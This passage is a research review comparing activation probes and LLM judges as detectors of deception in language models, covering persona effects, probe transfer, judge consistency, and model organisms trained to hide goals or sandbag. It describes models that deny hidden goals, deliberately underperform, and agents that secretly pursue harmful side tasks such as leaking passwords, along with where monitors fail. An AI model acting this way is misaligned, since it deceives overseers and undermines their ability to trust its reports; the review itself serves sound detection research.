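Something about the persona must affect the probe's verdicts, and one possibility is whether the answer follows instructions. Under a flat-earther prompt, a false answer follows the instructions and a true one breaks character. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with sums. Their prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and they compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the requested format. The standard probe scored 0.170, and nearly all the other published probes also ranked "[11]" above "(13)".

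But obedience can't be the whole explanation. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt did even worse on the bracket test, at 0.032, yet performed well under personas. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.990 on the bracket test and 0.171 under a shared persona.

Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row. Its training set includes questions asked under an instruction such as "always answer with No", where the obedient answer is false, so the probe can't use obedience as a shortcut. Its average was at least 0.900 on all three models they tested. It did worst on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about these worlds that facts inside the story become entangled with facts outside it.

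### Did the probe fail, or did the belief change?

Whether a probe has failed under a persona depends on whose beliefs it is supposed to track. Von Klinski and colleagues use the default assistant's beliefs as the standard, so a probe that accepts the flat-earther's claims is wrong. The same reading could be right if the aim is to find out what the current character treats as true. The default assistant is probably the better reference for protecting users, since a falsehood misinforms them whether or not the model is in character. An auditor needs to choose the reference before the test, because otherwise any result can count as a success.

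Von Klinski and colleagues' probe performs well, which shows that the assistant's view of the facts remains readable while the model plays someone else. It doesn't follow that the model still believes that view, because the information might be present without influencing the answer.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether the directions that truth probes read influence a model's answers. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41–89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and the probes' readings shifted in the same direction, as if the models' beliefs had changed. But removing the probes' truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%. A probe at the position where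 the model produces its answer accounted for no more than 18% of the effect, even though its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94.

The probe readings therefore changed along with the answers but did little to cause them. Ghosh is confident that the readings shifted but less sure of the mechanism. Removing a linear direction also leaves intact any truth information that the model stores in another form, so the model's beliefs may still have changed. But the result shows that a probe's shift towards "true" is not proof that they did.

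It also matters who makes the statement. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that Sturgeon and colleagues, in their role-play study, applied probes to statements they had placed in the user's turn. A model can process a user's claim without being willing to make it, so the two sets of results may reflect different things.

Models can also take on personas without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots*, simulated conversations about philosophy or with emotionally vulnerable users gradually moved three open models away from their assistant character, while coding conversations didn't. The persona experiments above used explicit prompts, and von Klinski and colleagues' conversations had only one turn. If a probe's verdict changes late in a long conversation, the persona may have changed even if the system prompt hasn't.

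### Changing what counts as true

Some tests deliberately change which statements count as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using 21 open models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. In the altered conditions, they treated fictional or invented statements as true, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and then counted how many real facts lost their "true" verdict.

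When the researchers put 100 such statements into a prompt, the models often stopped accepting real facts. For city locations, the median loss was 51–53% with invented places and 17–27% with places from well-known fiction. The corresponding losses for truth probes were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

This makes the probes look far steadier than the models' answers, but the two tests changed different things. The prompts gave the models new text to process. In the probe test, Dies and colleagues kept the activations the same and retrained the probe with new labels that still counted every real fact as true. The small losses show that a linear boundary can include some fictional truths without excluding many real ones. Testing whether a probe's verdicts survive the altered prompts would require applying a frozen probe to the activations that those prompts produce.

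### Moving to another kind of deception

An auditor will rarely have training examples of the exact deception they are looking for, so a probe has to transfer from other kinds. One researcher tested this on datasets of role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) responses released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In each of five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers to another dataset.

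That average combines weak transfers with a set of consistently inverted ones. Probes trained on role-playing had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, while the other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52. Reversing the inverted scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but an auditor would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them.

An important weakness of the test is that Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. A model with 1 billion parameters may not know the answers that the 70B model deliberately got wrong, in which case its activations would contain no sign of a lie. Yet probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 or more in every model, including the smallest, so they may have relied on something simpler than deception, such as the format of the answers.

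In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, and got a different result. Their role-playing probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the other test. They used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had selected for good transfer, while the other test used a layer about a quarter of the way through the network. Training details also differed. The choice of layer is a likely cause of the different results, given how much it mattered in Kumar's style tests. The inversion may therefore be due more to the probe than to how the model represents sandbagging.

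Yoo and Skapars then asked whether the same training data could produce a better probe. They found the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most and trained probes on small subsets of them. In one version, they chose the subset using labelled examples from the new setting. In another, they gave a language model examples from the role-playing data and used it to pick the 19 directions that seemed most likely to generalise.

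| New setting | All activations | Chosen by language model | Chosen with labels from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

In every column, the probe's weights come only from role-playing data, so the last column shows that those data contained a direction that transfers well but that ordinary training did not find. Without labels from the new setting, the language model recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, the setting least like the training data.

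Kumar's transfer tests suggest that a probe's success on one model is weak evidence that the same approach will work even on a close relative. Kumar took a probe trained on deliberately false answers to factual questions and tested it on cases where the model contradicts its own belief. The AUROC was 0.753 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.147 on the 27B model. Kumar argues that the choice of layer isn't responsible, because retraining at the best layer for the new task didn't help on average. But that check's averages don't match the results they are meant to reproduce. For the 12B model, the check's starting average is 0.711, while the six original transfer scores average 0.575.

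An auditor therefore needs at least some labelled honest and deceptive examples from the new setting, scored on the model under audit, before relying on a transferred probe. Without them, a low score is weak evidence of honesty. In the five small models, a probe trained on role-playing would not have distinguished the sandbagging responses from the honest ones.

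## Do detectors that read the model's output agree with themselves?

A judge model can give different verdicts when it is run twice on the same transcript. At temperature zero, recent judges mostly give the same verdict each time. Changing the judge's instructions, the order of the answers or the judge model usually changes more verdicts than rerunning the same setup.

Most of the evidence concerns judgments of quality, such as which of two chatbot answers is better. Few studies have directly tested the consistency of deception verdicts, which could be either higher or lower.

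### The same judge on the same text

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on every item, with random sampling on. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times on each of 29 tasks. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, and ran 17 of them three to five times on the same items. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the alignment of 100 outputs, three times each.

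| Study | Judge's task | Temperature | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Pick the better of two conversations | Sampling on | Alpha of 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563 for the three judges |
| Yagubyan | Pick the better of two answers | 1 | Mean flip rate of 13.6%, highest 56% |
| Norman and colleagues | Pick the better of two answers | 0 | Mean reliability of 0.944, range 0.888 to 0.992 |
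| Schreiber and Goldstein | Rate one output from 0 to 10 | 0 | ICC of 0.977 |

These figures are on different scales. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict on a task. Two runs disagree with each other more often. For example, if 14% of runs give the less common of two verdicts, two randomly chosen runs will differ 24% of the time. One task had a flip rate of 56%, which is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie. The most common verdict on that task appeared in only 22 of the 50 runs. Most tasks were much steadier, with a median flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other.

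Norman and colleagues describe their reliability figure as Krippendorff's alpha, but it looks like raw agreement between pairs of runs. When one of three runs disagrees with the other two, one third of the verdicts are in the minority and two thirds of the pairs disagree, so the rate of pair disagreement is twice the rate of minority verdicts. For GPT-5.4-mini, 5.7% of verdicts differed from the majority, so about 11.4% of pairs should disagree, giving a raw agreement of about 0.886. The reported reliability is 0.889, and the other judges with three runs fit the same pattern. Correcting for chance agreement, as alpha does, would probably lower the average from 0.944 to about 0.9.

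That is still far above Haldar and Hockenmaier's results on the same benchmark, MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Their most consistent judge, Qwen3 32B, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of items. A pair of its runs therefore agreed on at most 74% of items, compared with about 94% for the average judge in the later study.

### Why the results differ

Temperature probably explains much of the gap. When Yagubyan repeated the tasks at temperature zero, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One task still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computing system, but the test also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. Shuffling alone could produce a 50% flip rate, for example if the judge always picked the answer shown first.

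Verdicts also flip more often on borderline items. Yagubyan deliberately paired good answers with other good answers, and the judges' average scores for the two sets were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Norman and colleagues found that disagreement between identical runs rose from about 5.6% on MT-Bench to 8.7% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one answer is objectively correct.

A forced choice doesn't show how close two answers are. Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer separately, and the average gap between paired answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Scores for the same answer varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If two answers truly differ by 0.3 points and the noise follows a bell curve, one pair of scores will rank them in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

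Scoring therefore reveals a near-tie, but it doesn't make a single score more reliable. The same problem affects a deception judge that flags every rating of 8 or more, as in Cooney and colleagues' tests. A transcript with an average rating close to that cut-off could easily be flagged on one run and not on the next.

The choice of items also helps explain why Schreiber and Goldstein's ICC is so high. They chose 100 outputs with a balance of low, medium and high scores, and a wide spread of scores raises the ICC. Yagubyan's judges had ICCs of only 0.58 and 0.77 on answers that were nearly all good. With the same amount of noise, a test set whose true scores had a standard deviation of 3 points would give an ICC of about 0.96.

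Claude Haiku 4.5 was also less noisy, with an average standard deviation of 0.09 points per output. Raising its temperature to 0.3 changed its scores by only 0.21 points on average. But GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the same outputs differed from Haiku's by an average of 2.27 points. GPT-4.1-mini scored 81% of the outputs as either 0 or 10, compared with 39% for Haiku.

Running each judge many times doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. In Yagubyan's study, the two judges' majority verdicts over 50 runs still differed on 7 of the 29 tasks.

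### Rewording the question and swapping the answers

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether small changes in wording affect a model's labels. Four models labeled each rule as either checkable by a fixed procedure or requiring judgment. For example, "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" is checkable, while "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgment. Rhodes then placed the same rules inside different neutral phrases and counted how often a model contradicted its own label. A rule counted as borderline if the four models had disagreed on its label and as clear if they had all agreed.

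| Model | Flips on borderline rules | Flips on clear rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% |

Only GPT-4o and Claude Opus were much less stable on borderline rules. When Rhodes reran the original test months later at temperature zero, the three models that were still available unchanged repeated 97% to 99% of their labels, so the wording probably caused most of the flips by GPT-4o and Opus. The pattern changed with full paraphrases. Sonnet flipped on 25% of borderline rules and 8% of clear ones, while GPT-4o flipped on 15% and 8%, so a judge that passes one rewording test may fail another.

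Rewording the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent prompts and ran each 20 times per task on ten tasks with both judges. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain this many changes, because a majority of 20 runs matched the 50-run majority about 97% of the time. However, 20 comparisons are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

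*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. It uses an index of variation across prompts, on which 0.10 or less counts as consistent. Judges of text generally scored below 0.30, but only some scored 0.10 or less. Judges of images scored from 0.16 to 1.32.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. For the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, swapping the order changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Both rates are roughly twice the rate at which identical runs disagreed.

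Some judges were much more sensitive to answer order than others. Swapping the answers changed 12.7% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, yet swapping the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts there, so a judge can be consistent across runs and still be biased by answer order. A judge that rates one transcript at a time avoids this bias, but an auditor who asks a judge which of two transcripts is more deceptive needs to test for it.

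### Repeat tests on deception itself

To test whether a judge's deception verdicts are consistent, auditors need to compare its verdicts on each transcript across runs, because the overall deception rate can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in opposite directions.

Different judges can agree fairly well about deception when they use the same instructions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gave 600 responses and one rubric to GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two strongest judges had a kappa of 0.80, which means they agreed on about 90% of the responses if each flagged about half. The study's main judge had flagged half of these responses and passed the other half, so kappa could be lower on ordinary traffic.

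Disguised misconduct may be harder to judge consistently. *SciIntBench* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether models had followed research integrity rules. Agreement between the two judges (kappa) was 0.942 overall but 0.846 when the user's request was covert. Human annotators also agreed least on the covert requests, which suggests these cases are harder for any judge.

A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. In the same study, this happened with 4.5% of responses for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that such failures can distort deception rates. Several judges regraded stored transcripts of AI agents, and leaving out the unreadable verdicts brought one judge's deception rate closer to that of the original judge, GPT-5.1. The judges measured different amounts of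 deception, but all found more when the agents were instructed to deceive.

### Asking the model about itself

The wording of the follow-up question also affects a probe's accuracy. Besides their original "did you lie?" probe, Cooney and colleagues trained one probe on a question about whether the model was being honest and another on a question about whether its answer was truthful. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the original question and 0.79 for each alternative.

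Some individual models had larger changes than these medians suggest. On DeepSeek V3.2, balanced accuracy fell from 0.87 with the original question to 0.73 with the honesty question. On Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 0.70 to 0.79 with the truthfulness question. Since the probe changed along with the question, these results can't isolate the effect of the wording.

Taking the model's reply at face value can be even less reliable. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a "hidden objective", it said yes. When they asked about a "secret objective", it said no. A version trained to have a known hidden objective gave the same two answers. Changing one word would therefore have reversed the verdict on both models, and neither question distinguished between them.

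A model can also answer differently when asked about AI assistants in general than when asked about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their likely behaviour with what they did. Direct self-reports understated harmful conduct and had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement and raised the correlation to 0.16. Asking models to compare two situations raised it to 0.22.

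On two of the benchmarks, including one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the models almost always denied harmful behaviour when asked directly. Such consistent denials would score very well on a repeat test, but auditors could learn almost nothing from them about how the models behave.

### What reduces the variation?

**Setting the temperature to zero** removes most of the random variation within a judge, but the judge is still sensitive to wording and answer order. It also hides how close the judge was to the other verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning sampling off makes judges less accurate too, but their evidence is weak. On a test of whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, balanced accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, and none of these drops was clearly larger than the normal variation between sampled runs.

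**Averaging several scores** divides random noise by the square root of the number of runs. With Yagubyan's standard deviation of 0.6 points, four runs would reduce the noise to 0.3 and 16 runs to 0.15. A majority vote has a similar benefit. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test, a vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points compared with a single run. Neither method corrects a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

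**Judging both orders** exposes a preference for the first or second answer. An auditor can then accept a verdict only if the judge picks the same answer both times. This doubles the number of judgments and can leave many cases undecided. GPT-4o-mini would have had no accepted verdict on 38% of JudgeBench items. Judging both orders also can't detect biases that favour the same answer in either position.

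A written rubric can make judges agree without making them right. Rhodes gave the four models a longer rubric with a decision procedure and eight worked examples. The share of EU AI Act rules without a unanimous label fell from 65% to 34%. Across the AI Act and guidance from a US financial regulator, 71 rules went from disputed to unanimous. On those 71 rules, the new labels matched the reference labels 57.7% of the time, up from 49.3% for the models' earlier majority vote. Labeling all 71 checkable would have matched the reference 74.6% of the time.

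The choice of examples also mattered. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct, the models reached agreement on a partly different set of rules, and 75.9% of the new labels were right. On the rules for a deployed AI credit agent, the original long rubric did not reduce disagreement, and the models still disagreed on 33% of them.

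## When activation-based and output-based detectors disagree, which is right?

When a probe flags a response and a judge passes it, they may have different evidence. The judge has only the text, while the probe reads activations, which also depend on the model's weights and on any instructions the judge can't see.

Studies that ran both kinds of detector on the same labelled responses seem to conflict, and much of the conflict comes from whether the output-based judge could read the model's chain of thought. In June 2026, a judge that read the chain of thought clearly beat two probes on models trained to lie. In October 2026, probes beat judges that didn't have that access. Some of the remaining conflict comes from how the researchers built the probes.

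### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors: the standard probe, their own "did you lie?" probe, the classifier based on 50 unrelated questions, and a GPT-5.5 Pro judge that read the chain of thought. Among 31 open-weight models told to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones.

The harder test used 13 model organisms built from two versions of Qwen 27B. Each hides a behaviour, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. When a user asks about the behaviour, the organism acknowledges it in its chain of thought and then denies it in its answer. These are the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning as text:

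| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50-question classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on the organisms was 0.82, so on verdicts it won easily. But part of the probes' deficit comes from their thresholds, since the two probes have the same median AUROC and yet one gives much better verdicts than the other. If the honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold can give is

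$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For an AUROC of 0.75, this is 0.68. A better threshold could therefore close about half of the gap between the standard probe and the judge, but not all of it.

Training may not explain every failure. Cooney and colleagues also took the system prompts behind two of the organisms, both of which hide a belief about the user's gender, and gave them to ordinary models. The standard probe and the 50-question classifier were near chance on these models too, so they probably can't detect this kind of lie, whether it is prompted or trained. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted versions, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained ones.

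### Why these organisms favour the judge

To know that a model organism is lying, researchers need evidence that it believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues looked for that evidence in the chain of thought and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Because the judge read the same reasoning, this filter removed the lies that the judge would have been most likely to miss.

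The effect could be large. Suppose a model's reasoning reveals 60% of its lies, and a judge catches 90% of those but 10% of the others. The judge would catch 58% of all lies, but 90% of those that pass the filter. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their selection partly explains the 0.82. They also never told the subject models to hide their intentions from anyone reading the reasoning.

The researchers also checked the beliefs with tasks that need the hidden belief but don't ask about it. In one, the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. An organism that secretly believes the user is a woman should choose the feminine form. On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the belief 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94%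 of new maths questions. This is decent evidence that the beliefs are real, but it doesn't make the judge's test fairer.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of older model organisms and found a more basic problem, which is that there is limited evidence the models believe the opposite of what they say. Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. The researchers asked the unmodified model yes/no questions about hidden goals, training to conceal things, and gaming evaluations. It gave false confessions on 17–27% of the questions, depending on the dataset, although it had not been trained to do any of these things.

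These false confessions make the labels less reliable for both admissions and denials. When a version trained to have a secret goal admits to one, it may only be repeating what the original model would have said, and when it denies the goal, it may not know that it has one. A probe that scores such a denial as honest could be right, but the test would still count it as a miss.

### A contest between the two kinds

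Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026 by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, let outside teams try both approaches. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for lies by Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, including fine-tuned versions of these models. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other track, they could also access the suspect model's internals.

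EleutherAI, a research group that led both tracks for most of the month, published the AUROCs of the organisers' baseline detectors on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus:

| Baseline | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
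| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |

On Iris, the judge was excellent for every model, while the probes ranged from 0.338 to 0.989. The follow-up probe beat the judge on Qwen but was no better than guessing on Nemotron. On Notus, the judge and most of the probes were close to chance. The "did you lie?" probe was inverted for Gemma on Iris but not on Notus, so reversing its scores would have corrected the Iris result but made the Notus result worse.

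The baseline judge's failure on Notus didn't mean that the text lacked the answer. EleutherAI got much more out of a judge by giving it smaller tasks:

1. The judge answers the user's question from its own knowledge, with the suspect's reply hidden.
2. It rewrites the suspect's reply as a list of factual claims, without the persona and filler.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, once with "honest" as the first option and once with "deceptive" first.

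This raised the average AUROC on Notus from 0.56 to 0.88, although EleutherAI received repeated leaderboard feedback while developing the method. Its detector for the other track did slightly better, averaging 0.945 over both datasets compared with 0.926. But the extra information came mainly from asking the suspect model to assess its own conversation and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The team used a linear probe only when a transcript contained tool calls and the judge found no factual claims to check. The contest counts the suspect's yes/no probabilities as internal access, but they still measure its output.

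After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on a broader set of 28 deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. If one of these probes had disagreed with a good judge in an unfamiliar setting, the judge would usually have been more reliable.

The comparison probably favored judges, since many of the example lies concerned ordinary facts. For example, one model organism claimed that Panama City is the name of a country, which a judge with some knowledge of geography can recognize as false without learning anything about the model.

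### The same denial can be true or false

The October study, *Telling FIBS*, tested cases where knowledge of the world doesn't help detect a lie. Its researchers, mostly at FAR.AI, trained a version of Qwen 3.6 27B to recommend a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs to business customers and to deny having any such goal. They compared its false denials with the truthful denials of another model that has no interest in Bird Labs.

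With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and the same denial can come from either model organism. A judge's score is a function of the text alone, $f(x)$. If the same text $x$ is a lie from model A and the truth from model B, even a stronger judge must give both the same score on average, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe's score is $g(h_M(x))$, where $h_M(x)$ are the activations of model $M$ as it processes the text. These activations can differ between the two models even when the text is identical, and the probe's AUROC was 0.995.

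That result alone could be misleading, because two fine-tuned models have different activations for many reasons. Zolfaghari's probes could tell two models apart even when their fine-tuning data were random. A second test avoids this problem by using only the Bird Labs organism. It compared the organism's denials of its own goal with its truthful denials of other organisms' goals, and the probe scored 0.997. The questions differ between the two sets of denials, but the probe's training data contained nothing about which goal belonged to this organism. Each test compensates fairly well for the other's weaknesses.

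The researchers also changed one line of the system prompt to make the user appear to be a free customer. The organism had learned not to promote Bird Labs to these users. The AUROC fell to 0.745, and at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, down from 94%. A good detector should show this drop if the organism has no hidden goal in that role. An auditor who tested only the free-customer prompt would learn little about how the organism behaves with business customers.

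An EleutherAI experiment looks at first like a counterexample to the argument about text. The team collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. Three judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

The judges could do this because the questions differed. If a judge knows an answer, Gemma probably knows it too. Qwen 3.5 9B's ability to answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, and among questions that the judge knew equally well, its verdicts were no better than chance. This method needs a fact that both models might have learned, and the judges were at chance when the denials concerned the suspect model itself.

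*Telling FIBS* tested both an activation probe and an output-based method, which asked each model organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Over eight organisms, the output-based method had a median AUROC of 0.913 and the probe had 0.908. An auditor with access to a model's probabilities may therefore do about as well on hidden goals as one with access to its activations. An auditor who has only a saved transcript can't settle whether the model responded truthfully.

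*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives the general rule that a monitor that reads internals can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. This rule assumes an ideal reader, whereas a real judge can also do worse when the transcript contains the evidence it needs.

### Catching sabotage without the reasoning

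*Telling FIBS* also tested probes on AI agents that secretly pursue a second task while working for a user. The agents did ordinary office and programming jobs in two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, a hidden instruction also told them to do something harmful, such as sending money to a stranger's account or leaking passwords. The detectors had to flag each step that served the hidden task.

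The judges received the agent's actions and visible messages, but not its reasoning or system prompt. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best judges. The gap was much wider at a strict false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on Qwen 3.5 397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a judge based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

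The comparison isn't entirely even, because the agent's activations depend on its system prompt, which spells out the hidden task, and the judges never saw that prompt. But the probes must have detected something about the action itself, because a probe that only recognised the instruction would also flag the steps before the sabotage began, which the researchers counted as honest.

The follow-up question also helped. On BashArena, the researchers scored each step after asking the agent whether it had acted towards a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. An auditor who doesn't suspect a side task might not ask that question. The strongest commercial judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than the open-weight ones because their providers blocked many requests, so their results are weak evidence of how well they could do.

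Some of the evidence available to the judges was easy to spot. Depending on the task, between a fifth and two thirds of the Qwen agent's sabotage runs on BashArena contained phrases such as "side task" or "penetration test" in the visible text or commands. The probes still flagged more steps than the judges did.

None of the October judges could read the chain of thought, so these results show which detector does better without it. They don't overturn the June finding about judges, which is more relevant to an auditor whose judge can read candid reasoning.

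### Why did the newer probes do so much better?

The probe results are harder to reconcile. Cooney and colleagues' probes performed poorly on trained lies, while those in *Telling FIBS* performed well on seven of the same model organisms. The headline figures exaggerate the difference because one study emphasises balanced accuracy and the other AUROC. The median AUROC was 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe and 0.94 for the best new design.

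The new probes differ in both training data and structure. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half honest and half deceptive. Most come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The researchers paired both honest and deceptive first answers with both honest and deceptive replies to the follow-up, so that a lie in one doesn't reliably indicate a lie in the other. By contrast, the "did you lie?" probe was trained on answers about which country a city is in.

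The best new design, called an axial probe, is a small neural network that reads every token of the last exchange at six layers, whereas the older probe reads one token at one layer. The axial probe combines information across tokens first, then across layers.

To see how much the design mattered, the researchers trained ordinary single-layer linear probes on the same FIBS data. The probes' median AUROCs on the organisms ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers. The new design accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap between the studies when compared with the best of these layers, and for the whole gap when compared with the worst. Any remainder could come from the training data, the choice of honest examples, the wording of the questions or where each probe reads the response. Nobody has varied these one at a time.

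Access to the reasoning may also have mattered. The 0.94 comes from a test in which the organism's chain of thought stayed in the context, so the probe could draw on activations shaped by an explicit statement of the hidden belief. The researchers ran another test with the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added. The averages for each group of organisms show where this changed the result (AuditBench is a set of models with hidden behaviours, which Cooney and colleagues adapted):

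| Organisms | "Did you lie?" probe | New probe, reasoning kept | New probe, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AuditBench types | about 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Two gender types | about 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Maths sandbagger | about 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

For the AuditBench types, the new probe has a large advantage that doesn't depend on the reasoning. For the gender types, the advantage disappears when the reasoning is removed. On the maths organism, the new probe had no advantage to begin with. The reversal is therefore real for some hidden behaviours and doubtful for others.

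The label may be wrong for the maths organism. Its reasoning tends to state that it was trained to underperform, whereas the gender organisms' reasoning states directly that the user is a woman or a man. The researchers suggest that the maths organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about one without context. When they first gave it a maths question and left its answer in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the transcript then contained a wrong answer followed by a denial of underperforming, so the probe could have relied on evidence that a competent reader of the text could also see.

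A good AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts. With the reasoning removed and the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.69, close to the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their probe, although the two studies set their thresholds differently.

Neither study shows how any detector performs on trained lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning, which is the case where an auditor would most need a probe. *Telling FIBS* kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought judge had flagged and only the honest denials that it hadn't, so such a judge would get a perfect score on this test by construction.

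FIBS transcripts are mostly simple and artificial. FAR.AI's November follow-up, *SynthDeception* (2026), addresses this weakness by adding a fully synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several domains. It tests the FIBS probes on these scenarios across models of different sizes, and also tests new probes trained on the scenarios. Because it comes from the same organisation, it isn't an independent replication.

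### Censored models and open-ended audits

Results on politically censored models show a similar reversal. Casademunt and colleagues found that the standard probe barely beat chance on censored subjects. *Telling FIBS* used 90 of that study's questions with newer Chinese models, and all four of its probe designs scored at least 0.98 on every model with 9 billion parameters or more.

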